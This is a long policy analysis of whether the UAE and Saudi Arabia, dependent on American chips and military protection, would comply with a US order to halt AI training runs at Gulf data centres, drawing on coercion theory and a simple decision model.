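# Gulf states' dependence on the United States and their compliance with an AI halt order

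## American-supplied data centres in the Gulf and what a halt order would ask of them

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building some of the largest AI data centres outside the United States, with chips from American companies. Both countries also rely on American military protection and have promised to invest heavily in the American economy. Some observers infer that the two governments would obey if Washington ordered AI work in their countries to stop during a crisis. Testing that inference requires knowing who controls the machines, how many are running, and what such an order would require a foreign government to do.

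The chips in question are accelerators, or AI chips, which do the heavy parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia, an American company, sells the ones that matter most here. Its current generation is Blackwell, which includes the B200 and GB300, and Vera Rubin systems are due to follow in the Gulf in 2027. Companies state compute, the processing capacity that accelerators supply, in either chips or megawatts of electric power, and the two measures convert only roughly. Mohammed Soliman, in a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, equated a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) with about 500,000 chips, which works out at two kilowatts a chip.

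AI developers need accelerators both to train models and to run them for users. In a training run, thousands of accelerators work together for weeks or months to set a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. A government that wanted to stop dangerous AI work might try to halt either training or use.

### The companies and their owners

The central Emirati company is G42, an AI firm in Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls it, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. G42's subsidiaries include Khazna, for data centres, and Core42, for cloud computing. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, buys stakes in AI businesses and data centres, many of them abroad, so a halt order in the UAE would affect it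 less directly than G42.

Saudi Arabia has put most of its effort into one company, Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), from a small trade site, reports that the state oil company, Saudi Aramco, has a 49% stake, but the Saudi state is the owner on either account.

American companies have different roles in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, though Nvidia sells chips to both. In the UAE, G42 is building the Stargate UAE cluster with Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank, and OpenAI and Oracle are intended to operate it. In Saudi Arabia, by contrast, Alhamawi (2026) reports in *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027* that Humain's chief executive plans for the company to own its entire stack and to build and operate it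 inside the kingdom.

### What the May 2025 deals promised

On 15 May 2025, President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled in Abu Dhabi the largest project to come out of Trump's Gulf tour. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5-gigawatt campus on ten square miles that G42 would build and then operate with several American companies. The partners reserved its compute for approved cloud providers and American hyperscalers, which are very large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft.

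The chip numbers come from press reports, not official texts. *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, published in the law and policy journal Just Security, cites reports that Washington would let the UAE buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres on the campus. At full size the site could hold 2.5 million B200s. The largest AI cluster in the world at the time, Elon Musk's Colossus in Tennessee, had 200,000 high-end chips. One unnamed American official thought the most powerful training facility of 2029 could be in the UAE.

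Saudi Arabia's package was smaller and vaguer. It provided access to around 1 gigawatt of compute, with an initial order of 18,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia announced only up to 500 megawatts over five years, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). In November 2025 Humain raised the target to as many as 600,000 chips over three years, including some intended for sites in the United States.

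For a halt order, the more important gap in these deals concerned US control over the chips. Just Security pointed out that nobody outside the negotiations knew how much say the US government would keep over their use, or what penalties it could impose for a violation.

### What was licensed, delivered and running by late 2026

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that this is enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. G42's allotment was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that the press had reported in May.

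Chip deliveries lagged even further behind. When Commerce lifted its restrictions on AI chips for the UAE in July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services reportedly run on them.

Construction in the UAE is further along than in Saudi Arabia. Stargate UAE, the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, with its first 200 megawatts due in 2026. In December Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings for those 200 megawatts, and Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, added that the developer was about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt site in Ajman. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the Abu Dhabi facility was only then entering commissioning, the phase of testing before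 service. At the Middle East Institute's ratio, 200 megawatts would take about 100,000 chips, nearly three times the number licensed for G42 in November 2025.

The remaining 4 gigawatts may not be built on that campus. Four people told Reuters that Emirati officials began planning a network of sites across the country after Iranian strikes on data centres in the region. G42 maintained that work was progressing as planned.

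Humain's projects are at an earlier stage, and they are easy to confuse with one another because the company announces them in quick succession:

- At Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, Humain and the developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5 gigawatts, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Nebius, an AI cloud provider based in Amsterdam, may take up to half of that first phase under the preliminary agreement in Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*.
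- In Riyadh, Humain was still seeking a builder for a 100-megawatt data centre in mid-October, as MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) records.
- A 6-gigawatt campus has a contractor for its infrastructure, but on an "early contractor involvement" basis, a form of contract that brings a builder in while the design is still open. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) is evidence of a plan, not of capacity.

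In the newest contract for actual chips, signed in October 2026, Humain and Nvidia agreed on an expansion of up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips. Some 6,000 of these are Blackwells, with deployment planned to start before the end of the year. The other 21,000 are Vera Rubin chips for mid-2027, still subject to final agreements. Most of the Rubin batch, 50 megawatts, is for an American customer whom The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name. The Rubin systems need about 3.3 kilowatts a chip, so a megawatt will power fewer (though faster) chips in 2027 than in 2025. Humain has not made clear whether the 84 megawatts are additional to its earlier targets. Two loans it signed in November show the same gap between its planned capacity and its stock of chips. One pays for chips to fill about 25 megawatts, and the other pays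 for grid connections sized for 1 gigawatt.

Both countries have little computing capacity installed, and the Gulf's importance rests almost entirely on what is still to be built. The 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi are 4% of the planned 5 gigawatts and were not yet in service in early December. Humain's working compute is probably well below the 100 megawatts that its first licence would fill. A halt order this winter would have had little to stop at these projects, but a later one would have more to stop as each phase opens.

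It is also uncertain how much of this compute will train frontier models. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has described Stargate UAE as a way to connect Emirati agencies and businesses to the most advanced models, which means running models rather than training them. Saudi officials had begun to stress applications over new models even before the war with Iran. Still, a site with 100,000 Blackwell chips would have half as many chips as Colossus had in 2025, and newer ones. That is ample for a serious training run if the operator chose to attempt one.

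### The nearest precedent: June 2026

A halt order here means an instruction from the US government to stop an AI training run or shut down AI compute at a given site. Compliance means carrying out the order in full, on time, and in a way that the United States can check. An operator that paused a run for an afternoon, or moved it to a second building, would not have complied.

Washington has never publicly given a halt order to a data centre abroad. The closest case is an order it gave to an American company. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*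 (2026) explains that the company could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for every customer. It did so that night. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at 12:25 the next morning, about seven hours after the directive arrived.

The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department had sent such letters before, mostly about chip equipment and shipments to China, but had never used one so broadly.

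The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious use. The department kept the option of reimposing the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). As of October, the administration had not released the framework it now uses to review models (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so foreign governments still cannot tell what would trigger another order.

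The episode shows that a legal order can make a company comply very quickly even when it disagrees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. Anthropic called the later directive a misunderstanding but obeyed it because American law required it to.

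Washington would lack that force with a foreign site. Anthropic's managers answer to American courts, and the company could switch the models off from its own systems. Customers in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh lost access along with everyone else, and neither government had a decision to make. The order also concerned access to two finished models. Commerce did not tell Anthropic to end a training run or turn off any accelerators, and the company's other models stayed online.

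Export-control law applies to American technology abroad, but only up to a point. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter that ended the June restrictions, which freed the two models for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer". A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of hands within one. Running a chip where the seller lawfully delivered it is neither. To stop a cluster that Humain owns, Commerce would have to rely mainly on conditions in the original licences. The November 2025 approvals carried "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but the department had not made them public when Soliman wrote, and nothing known about them requires a buyer to shut down on request. Commerce can no longer rely on even licence conditions to stop G42. Since the July 2026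 rule, the company can buy chips without such conditions, and the limits that came with its earlier licences no longer apply, according to Just Security.

### What the host would have to do

Washington can take some measures without the host government's consent. It can disable the chips remotely, where the hardware permits it, and use American control over the staff and model weights that a site depends on. For other measures, what Washington needs from the host government depends on who operates the site.

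If an American company runs the data centre, as OpenAI and Oracle are to do at Stargate UAE, the order goes to the company under American law, much as in June, and the company ends the run. The host state only has to avoid interfering. It must not order local staff to carry on, take over the building, block the company's commands from abroad, or turn away inspectors. A host that wanted to defy Washington would have to do something conspicuous. But Just Security listed trying to seize the chips as one of the Gulf states' options if AI became so important to them that they felt they needed more control over it.

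This case is harder if a Gulf company owns the hardware. In 2025 it was unclear whether G42 might own the entire Abu Dhabi cluster and rent most of it to American companies. A tenant can stop its own training run, but it cannot prevent the owner from renting the same racks to someone else afterwards. If G42 did own the cluster, an order to end one run would require only that the host not interfere, but an order to keep the chips idle would also need G42's agreement. The same would hold for the American customer's 50 megawatts in Saudi Arabia if Humain owns the chips.

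An operator that belongs to the host country can defeat the order by doing nothing. To comply, G42 or Humain would itself have to end the training run, power down the accelerators, keep them off, and let Americans verify that it had done so. A pause would do little technical harm, since developers save a run's progress at intervals and can resume it later. But the decision would hardly be a commercial one. The UAE president's brother controls G42 and the Saudi state controls Humain, so an order to either company is in effect a request to its government.

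The two states may be moving in opposite directions on this point. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American investors, which would give Washington more oversight of the operator, though the land and power supply would stay Emirati. Humain is keeping ownership and operation. It also planned to offer a 3-trillion-parameter open-weight model in Saudi Arabia from December 2026. Anyone who has a copy of such a model's weights can run it on their own machines, so no developer in California could withdraw it as Anthropic withdrew Fable. Stopping the model would require shutting down the computers that run it.

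A halt order would be hardest for the host government to carry out if the operator refused to comply or was outside the reach of both governments' company law. Nebius, a Dutch-based tenant at the Saudi site Oxagon, could become an example. The host would then have to use force, by sending police into the building or having the utility cut the power. It would be doing this to a business it had invited in, at a foreign government's request and perhaps within hours.

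At full capacity the Abu Dhabi campus could draw as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. A load of that size is easy to find and hard to disguise, which would help in enforcing a halt through the power grid. But the redesign that Emirati officials are considering against air attack would also make a shutdown harder to impose from outside, because it includes backup power and cooling, underground halls, and facilities inside mountains for the most sensitive data. If the grid connection to such a site were cut, its generators would start, and the police would still have to go in.

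## The argument from dependence to compliance, premise by premise

If a halt order needs the host's police, its power company or an operator that its rulers own, the decision belongs to the host government. The case for expecting obedience is that a government so dependent on the United States could not afford to refuse. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. The host depends on the United States for goods it values highly, chiefly military protection, accelerators and a safe place to invest.
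2. It could not replace these goods in time.
3. Washington can withdraw them.
4. The host believes that Washington would withdraw them if it refused.
5. Losing them would cost the host more than obeying.
6. So the host obeys.

Nobody appears to have published the whole argument. Writers on the Gulf's AI deals have defended parts of it, usually while discussing how to keep China from getting chips and without considering a halt order. The list reconstructs the argument from those parts.

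### Dependence and leverage

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) examined how Nazi Germany had used trade to gain influence over the small states of south-eastern Europe. He reasoned that because any government can stop its citizens' trade with another country, it has power over a partner that the stoppage would hurt. That power depends on how much the partner gains from the trade and how long and painful it would be to find other buyers and sellers. Germany accounted for most of Bulgaria's trade but Bulgaria for only a small share of Germany's, so a stoppage would have seriously hurt only Bulgaria.

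Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). Sensitivity is how much a change abroad harms a country before it adjusts its policies. Vulnerability is how much harm remains after it has adjusted as well as it can. Two countries that import the same share of their oil are equally sensitive to a price rise, but the one that can switch to its own coal is less vulnerable. Vulnerability is usually the better guide to power, because a country that can avoid harm by adjusting has less reason to give in.

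In a crisis that lasts days, only sensitivity counts, because nobody finds a new supplier of accelerators or air defences in a week. But some losses take time to be felt. If Washington stopped chip shipments tomorrow, the accelerators already installed in either country would keep working. A host can therefore be very vulnerable to a chip cutoff over five years but hardly feel it in the week when Washington wants a run stopped.

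Leverage is the ability to change another state's choice by threatening a loss it cannot easily avoid. When one state depends on another, the second can threaten such a loss but may not be willing to inflict it. Leverage also varies with what is demanded. Pressure that makes a company change its equipment supplier may be far too weak to make a government switch off a computing cluster it considers vital.

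### Who defends the premises and who doubts them

The claim that the two states need American goods and cannot get them elsewhere is easiest to defend for chips. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, published after Trump's May 2025 tour, said that both countries had ambitious AI plans but lacked high-end chips, which only the United States could provide at scale. It proposed that Washington make continued access conditional on concessions, such as limits on Gulf investment in Chinese AI companies. Just Security also described the United States as the only large-scale supplier, but added the qualifier "for now".

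Others think the Gulf states have an alternative to the United States. In *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin call China a viable alternative for both countries, with less advanced technology but looser export rules. The Middle East Institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US* likewise holds that the Gulf states could pursue their AI ambitions without Washington, by a longer and more complex path involving Beijing. That path would not help a government that must answer within days, but it would limit the losses from a quarrel with Washington over the next decade, which matters to a government weighing those losses.

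*Silicon Statecraft* (War on the Rocks, 2025), by the US Army special operations veteran Kody McKinley, gives the most confident account of Washington's power to withdraw what it supplies. McKinley argued that once a Gulf partner accepts American safeguards, Washington gains leverage through access to models, the location of data and administrator privileges, all of which it can audit or revoke. The leading example was Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024, which came with deeper audits, the use of Microsoft's cloud and an unwinding of G42's ties to the Chinese company Huawei. McKinley expected such dependencies to give Washington "real veto power when security lines are crossed".

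McKinley also called this leverage fragile, since controls that look strict on paper can fail in practice, and recommended contract clauses that would automatically reduce a customer's compute after a violation. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, similarly argues that the success of the Emirati and Saudi partnerships depends on effective governance mechanisms and sustained American leverage. Washington has since loosened its controls in the UAE. Just Security judged that the July 2026 rule gave up control over compute and left the US government with less visibility, legal authority and freedom to act in the Gulf. A later administration could reverse the rule, but to cut off G42's chips today, the Commerce Department would first have to restore a licence requirement, through a new rule or a letter to the seller like the one Anthropic received in June.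 Humain's chips still require licences, so the department could cut them off by no longer approving those.

Yacoubian and Zabin add a structural doubt, arguing that oil can be captured at a particular place, whereas compute depends on several chokepoints, including chips, software, energy and data centres. This rules out the dominance that oil embargoes once gave and makes any pressure more limited and conditional. The United States controls the chips and much of the software, but the host country controls the electricity and the land.

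Whether the host would believe a threat depends partly on how much carrying it out would hurt Americans. CSIS describes the relationship as "asymmetric interdependence", in which Washington relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly while the Gulf relies on American technology to diversify its economies. Another Lawfare article, written before the Biden administration's chip-export rule was due to take effect in May 2025, suggested that the UAE could use its pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States as leverage against the rule. The Trump administration scrapped the rule days before the deadline. Nvidia and Microsoft had also lobbied hard to have it scrapped, so the pledge may have made little difference, but Emirati officials could reasonably have concluded that money can get American rules withdrawn.

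The two governments' ties with China also give reason to doubt that dependence would lead to compliance. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology adviser to the research institute RAND, told Axios in May 2025 that the Gulf states would always hedge, keeping useful ties with both powers rather than picking a side (*Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*). He also asked how much control anyone has over hardware "sitting thousands of miles away in the desert". CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* urged American officials to be realistic about this hedging and to ask what the Emirati government was doing about technology companies other than G42. A government that has spent years avoiding sole reliance on Washington has presumably thought about how it would refuse an American request.

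Writers have given least attention to the claim that the loss would harm a government more than obeying would. The concessions they propose are small compared with a halt order. Lawfare's list included replacing the Chinese cloud services behind some government platforms and steering investment towards American priorities. A halt order would require a government to idle a cluster that cost billions of dollars, possibly while rival clusters elsewhere kept running. A government willing to drop a Chinese cloud contract to keep its chips might still refuse to stop using those chips.

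### Preventing a seizure and stopping a run

A halt order can contain two different demands, and the economist Thomas Schelling supplied the terms for them in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). Deterrence uses a threat to keep someone from starting something, as in "do not seize the site." Compellence, a word Schelling proposed, uses a threat to make someone act, as in "stop the run now." Schelling treated ending an activity already under way as close to compellence, because the other side has to change what it is doing.

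Deterrence is generally easier than compulsion. To deter, Washington can state its threat and wait, and the host complies by doing nothing. To compel, Washington has to act first and often has to keep up the punishment until the host gives in, so it needs a punishment it can itself tolerate for that long. It also has to set a deadline that leaves the host enough time to comply but falls before the run finishes.

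Whether Washington needs to deter or compel depends on who runs the site. Stargate UAE has American operators, so Washington mainly needs to deter the host from interfering. At a site that Humain or G42 runs itself, Washington has to compel compliance. The same degree of dependence might be enough to protect an American operator in Abu Dhabi but not enough to make Humain comply.

Much of the pressure that dependence makes possible works slowly. Schelling compared it to a landlord shutting off a tenant's water and electricity and letting the discomfort build up. In 1945 President Truman stopped supplies to the French army until it withdrew from the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, which it did because it could not manage without them. This kind of pressure is unlikely to provoke a fight, but as Schelling noted, a cutoff of supplies does little in the first day or two. In a crisis measured in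 hours, Washington would have to threaten something that hurts at once, or rely on the host's fear of losses that would build up later.

Making a very large threat does not solve the problem. Schelling pointed out that a tripwire can threaten destruction far out of proportion to what it guards, because nothing explodes if it works. A compellent threat of that size is hard to believe because the side making it has to choose to carry it out. Riyadh would know that abandoning the defence of Saudi Arabia over one training run would damage American interests as well as Saudi ones.

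A halt order is simpler in one respect than most compellent demands, which usually raise the question of how much the target must do. Schelling thought this question might not arise for a distinct, well-defined activity such as reconnaissance flights. A named training run at a named site is about as distinct. But an order to stop "dangerous AI work" would leave the host to decide what that covered, and the host would probably read it narrowly.

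### Why a threat needs an assurance

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because the host must also expect that obeying will spare it the threatened loss. Every coercive threat therefore needs an assurance, a credible promise that the state will not suffer that loss if it obeys. In Schelling's example, "One more step and I shoot" gives the listener a reason to stop only if stopping prevents the shot.

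With deterrence, each day that the intruder stays back and nobody fires more or less confirms the assurances. With compellence, the target gives something up first and learns afterwards whether that was enough, and it may suspect that a further demand will follow. A host that shut down a cluster would want to know that American protection would continue, that the chips on order would still arrive, and that the order would not spread to the rest of the site. Washington would worry that the host might restart the run a month later. Schelling's remedy for this is a pledge, a hostage, or a threat that the coercer can repeat. But a threat that Washington can repeat at will would make the host doubt that giving way had made it any safer.

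*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro, argues that power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less believable. A reputation for sparing those who complied in the past can make those promises believable. Brown University's *The Art of Coercion*, a summary of a book by the political scientist Reid Pauly, reports that strong states succeed in coercion only about a third of the time. Pauly attributes many of the failures to the target's belief that it would suffer whether or not it complied.

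That rate may be too pessimistic for the Gulf. Pauly illustrates the argument with South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, none of which relied on American protection. Partners that do rely on it may give way privately before anyone issues a threat, and a count can easily miss those successes. But assurances would still be a problem between partners, because Washington often ties several demands to one reward. Before the Commerce Department authorised chip sales in November 2025, it reportedly pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges, according to Just Security, while other officials worried about Emirati links to China. If access to chips also depends on investment and ties to China, a host could obey a halt order and still lose the chips. Schelling saw the same problem with his own children, when the vague threat of his anger stopped working on one child because another child pointed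 out that he was already angry.

### Degrees of compliance

A host has more choices than obeying and refusing. Six outcomes are worth separating, because they leave Washington in very different positions.

| Outcome | What the host does | What happens to the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Stops the run by the deadline, keeps the chips idle and admits inspectors | It ends, and Washington can confirm this |
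| Late compliance | Stops the run after the deadline, perhaps after asking for legal papers or a call between leaders | It gains days or weeks of training |
| Partial compliance | Stops the named run but leaves other chips on, or keeps inspectors out of some buildings | It ends, but related work may continue |
| Feigned compliance | Announces a stop while the work goes on, there or at another site | It continues, and Washington thinks it has ended |
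| Refusal | Declines openly | It continues, and Washington knows |
| Seizure | Takes over an American-run site, with its chips or model weights | It passes out of American control |

Compliance can come too late to stop a run. If the run has nine days left and the host agrees at once to halt it but takes ten days to make the arrangements, the run will finish. Feigned compliance may be worse for Washington than open refusal, because American officials would stop looking for other ways to end the run.

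Partial compliance is probably the easiest choice for a government that wants to offend nobody, and the UAE may have made it before. G42 gave up its investments in Chinese companies such as ByteDance in 2024, which helped clear the way for Microsoft's investment. But Lawfare notes that the assets moved to a new investment vehicle controlled by the national security adviser who also controls G42. If a host treated a halt order the same way, G42 or Humain might stop a run while a sister company continued it in another building.

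Given these distinctions, "dependence ensures compliance" has to mean that dependence produces full compliance in every situation in which Washington might plausibly give the order. "Makes compliance likely" is a weaker claim, and it leaves open which outcome in the table is likely. Even a reader who is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, should be only 59% sure that all five hold. Adding the need for an assurance, also at 90%, lowers that to 53%. The true figures would be somewhat higher, though still well short of certainty, because the premises tend to hold or fail together: a threat to withdraw support is more believable when the government can easily carry it out. A host might also comply because it shared Washington's fear of the run, which would be a good outcome but not one caused by dependence.

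### A simple rule for the host's decision

A small formula shows how these pieces fit together. Let C be the cost of obeying and L the threatened loss, both on the same scale and as the host's rulers see them. Let p be the chance that Washington punishes a refusal, and r the chance that the host suffers L even though it obeyed. A refusal then costs the host p × L on average, and obedience costs C + r × L. The host obeys if refusing would cost more, which simplifies to:

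(p − r) × L > C

Suppose C is 20, L is 100, p is 0.5 and r is 0.1. The left-hand side is 0.4 × 100, or 40, which exceeds 20, so the host obeys. Now suppose the host has come to see the run as vital, which raises C to 60. It also doubts Washington's resolve a little more and trusts its promises a little less, so p is 0.4 and r is 0.2. The left-hand side falls to 20, which is below 60, and the host refuses even though the threatened loss is still 100. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured these quantities for Abu Dhabi or Riyadh.

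The increase in C alone would have been enough to make the host refuse, since 40 is less than 60. The changes in p and r alone would have left the host exactly undecided, with 20 on each side. To restore obedience after all three changes, Washington would have to threaten a loss of more than 300, over three times the original. If the host thinks it is as likely to suffer after obeying as after refusing, p − r is zero and no threatened loss, however large, would make it obey.

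Dependence mostly determines L. The other three quantities come from the host's experience of Washington and from the crisis itself, which could shift all three at once. The July 2026 rule probably lowered both p and r for the UAE's chips, because Washington now has to do more to cut the country off, whether or not it has a reason. Saudi Arabia still needs licences, so it has more cause than the UAE to fear losing its chips, whether it refuses or obeys.

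A milder threat can work better than a severe one, because Washington is often least likely to carry out the punishments that would hurt the host most. With C at 20 and r at 0.05, suppose the host thinks that refusing would bring an 80% chance of a chip cutoff, which would harm it by 30. The left-hand side is 22.5, so the host obeys. If the threat is instead a withdrawal of military protection, which would harm the host by 100 but which it thinks only 20% likely, the left-hand side is 15 and it refuses.

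The same arithmetic shows why inspection matters. In the first example, obeying costs the host 30 in all and refusing costs 50. If the host could pretend to obey at a cost of 5, with a one-in-five chance of suffering the loss, its expected cost would be 25 and pretending would be its best choice. Inspectors would have to raise that chance above one in four to make honest compliance cheaper.

The rule ignores the humiliation of obeying in public. A ruler may refuse an order for that reason even if obeying would otherwise do him little harm, so a quiet request might succeed where an open threat would fail. The rule also treats each government as one person with one set of interests. Military commanders who depend on American air defences would weigh a halt order differently from executives whose cluster it would idle. In the UAE, the national security adviser also controls G42, so one person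 would settle much of that conflict. The US government is not a single actor either, and a promise from the Commerce Department does not bind Congress or the next president.

Finally, p and r are the host's guesses, and they can be wrong. American officials might be certain that they would punish a refusal while the host put the chance at one in five. The host would then refuse, the punishment would hurt both countries, and the run would continue.

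## Military protection: what is promised and whether it could be withdrawn

The most serious threat Washington could make is probably to withdraw its protection from attack. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are within range of Iranian missiles, and both have come under fire since the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Whether this threat would make either government switch off a cluster depends on what the United States has promised, what its support does in practice, and how likely a US withdrawal seems.

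### The promises on paper

The American promise to the UAE dates from 23 September 2024, when President Biden received the Emirati president and recognised the UAE as a Major Defense Partner, a status only India shared. In the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan* (2024), Biden affirmed an American commitment to the UAE's "security and territorial defense" and to helping it obtain the means to defend itself. The status brings joint training, exercises and military cooperation, but not a pledge to fight. In the same statement, the two leaders welcomed Microsoft's investment in G42 and a set of AI principles that Sheikh Tahnoun and his American counterpart had endorsed that day, so the two governments were already treating defence and AI as parts of one relationship.

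The United States has promised Saudi Arabia more weapons but given it little more certainty of being defended. On 18 November 2025 Trump and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman signed a Strategic Defense Agreement. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025), the agreement makes it easier for American defence firms to work in the kingdom, secures Saudi money to defray American costs, and affirms that Riyadh sees the United States as its primary strategic partner. Trump also approved future deliveries of F-35 fighters and agreed to sell nearly 300 tanks. The fact sheet mentions no duty to defend the kingdom. Trump indicated to reporters that the agreement did commit the United States to defend Saudi Arabia from attack, but the Soufan Center (2025), a security research group, noted that he gave no details.

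During the same visit Trump announced that he would make Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally. Al Majalla's *No US-Saudi defence treaty yet, but a good first step* points out that this status carries no obligation of mutual defence and that Washington can revoke it at any time. Froman (2025), the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, judged that the Saudis got most of what they wanted except a mutual defence treaty, which would need the Senate's consent and which American officials had linked to Saudi recognition of Israel.

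Qatar has the most strongly worded promise of the three. Israel bombed a meeting of Hamas officials in Doha in September 2025, and three weeks later Trump signed an executive order, *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* (Federal Register, 2025). The order makes it American policy to "guarantee" Qatar's safety and borders if an outside power attacks. It requires the United States to treat an armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own peace and security, and to respond with "all lawful and appropriate measures", including military ones "if necessary". Critical infrastructure could plausibly include a data centre. Neither the Emirati statement nor the White House's summary of the Saudi agreement has anything similar.

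Even the executive order on Qatar does not bind the United States to fight. The president decides which measures are appropriate and whether force is necessary, and Qatar gains no enforceable right. CSIS's *Why Trump’s Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* notes that the next president could easily reverse the order. The NATO treaty gives each member similar discretion to take such action "as it deems necessary", but the treaty, unlike the order, has the Senate's consent and decades of practice behind it.

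These loose terms make a US threat to withdraw protection easier to carry out, since a president could drop the promise to either state without asking the Senate or breaking a defence treaty. They also weaken US assurances, because a ruler who obeyed a halt order would have only the current president's word that protection would continue. A treaty would make the threat harder to carry out and the assurances stronger.

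### What the host would lose, and how soon

American protection consists of missile launch warnings, interceptors, spare parts for air-defence batteries, people who can repair them, and American forces nearby. The host states own much of this equipment. The UAE, for example, has two American systems, THAAD, which stops ballistic missiles at high altitude, and Patriot, which stops them lower down. It also has South Korean, Israeli, Russian and Emirati systems. If American forces left, the batteries a host owns would stay, but it would depend on deliveries of interceptors and spare parts to keep the American ones working.

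Interceptors can run out quickly. The UAE shot down 161 ballistic missiles in the first three days of the war, according to its defence ministry. Crews commonly fire two interceptors at each missile, so this would have taken about 320. Over the next month the rate fell to around nine missiles a day, which would have taken about 18 interceptors. Neither the UAE nor the United States publishes its stocks, but a country that began with 300 interceptors would have run out within three days at the first rate and in a little over two weeks at the second.

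The other times in the table below are rough estimates based on how each kind of support works. They depend heavily on whether the host is under attack.

| Support | What Washington could do | When a host under attack would feel it | When a host at peace would feel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warning | Stop sharing satellite data on launches | At the next launch | Hardly at all |
| American forces and bases | Stop flying patrols, then remove aircraft and crews | Within days | Weeks or months, though investors would react to the news at once |
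| Interceptors | Hold back new deliveries | Days to weeks | Only when the next war began |
| Contractors | Order American maintenance staff home | One to several weeks | A few months |
| Spare parts and software | Stop shipments and updates | Weeks to months | Several months or more |
| New aircraft and tanks | Suspend deliveries | Years | Years |

A host at peace would feel almost none of these losses before a halt order's deadline, but one under attack would feel the loss of missile warning immediately and of patrols or interceptors soon afterwards. The war has therefore given Washington a faster way to pressure both governments than it had when they signed their AI deals in 2025.

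Other governments could replace some of this support if the United States withdrew it. During the spring, Britain flew defensive sorties in the UAE, France sent Rafale fighters to protect its bases there, and Australia promised an early-warning aircraft and missiles. But all three are American allies, and they might well side with Washington if it were trying to stop a training run it considered dangerous.

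### The war as a test

Iran answered the first American and Israeli strikes by firing at American bases and at the countries that hosted them. It attacked the UAE more heavily than any other country. By 10 May the Emirati government had counted 15 people killed and 551 ballistic missiles, 2,265 drones and 29 cruise missiles shot down. Drones and falling debris damaged Dubai's airport and the port of Fujairah, and a fire shut the UAE's largest oil refinery. Three Saudi civilians and two American soldiers died in Saudi Arabia, where Iranian strikes damaged the Ras Tanura refinery and the American embassy in Riyadh.

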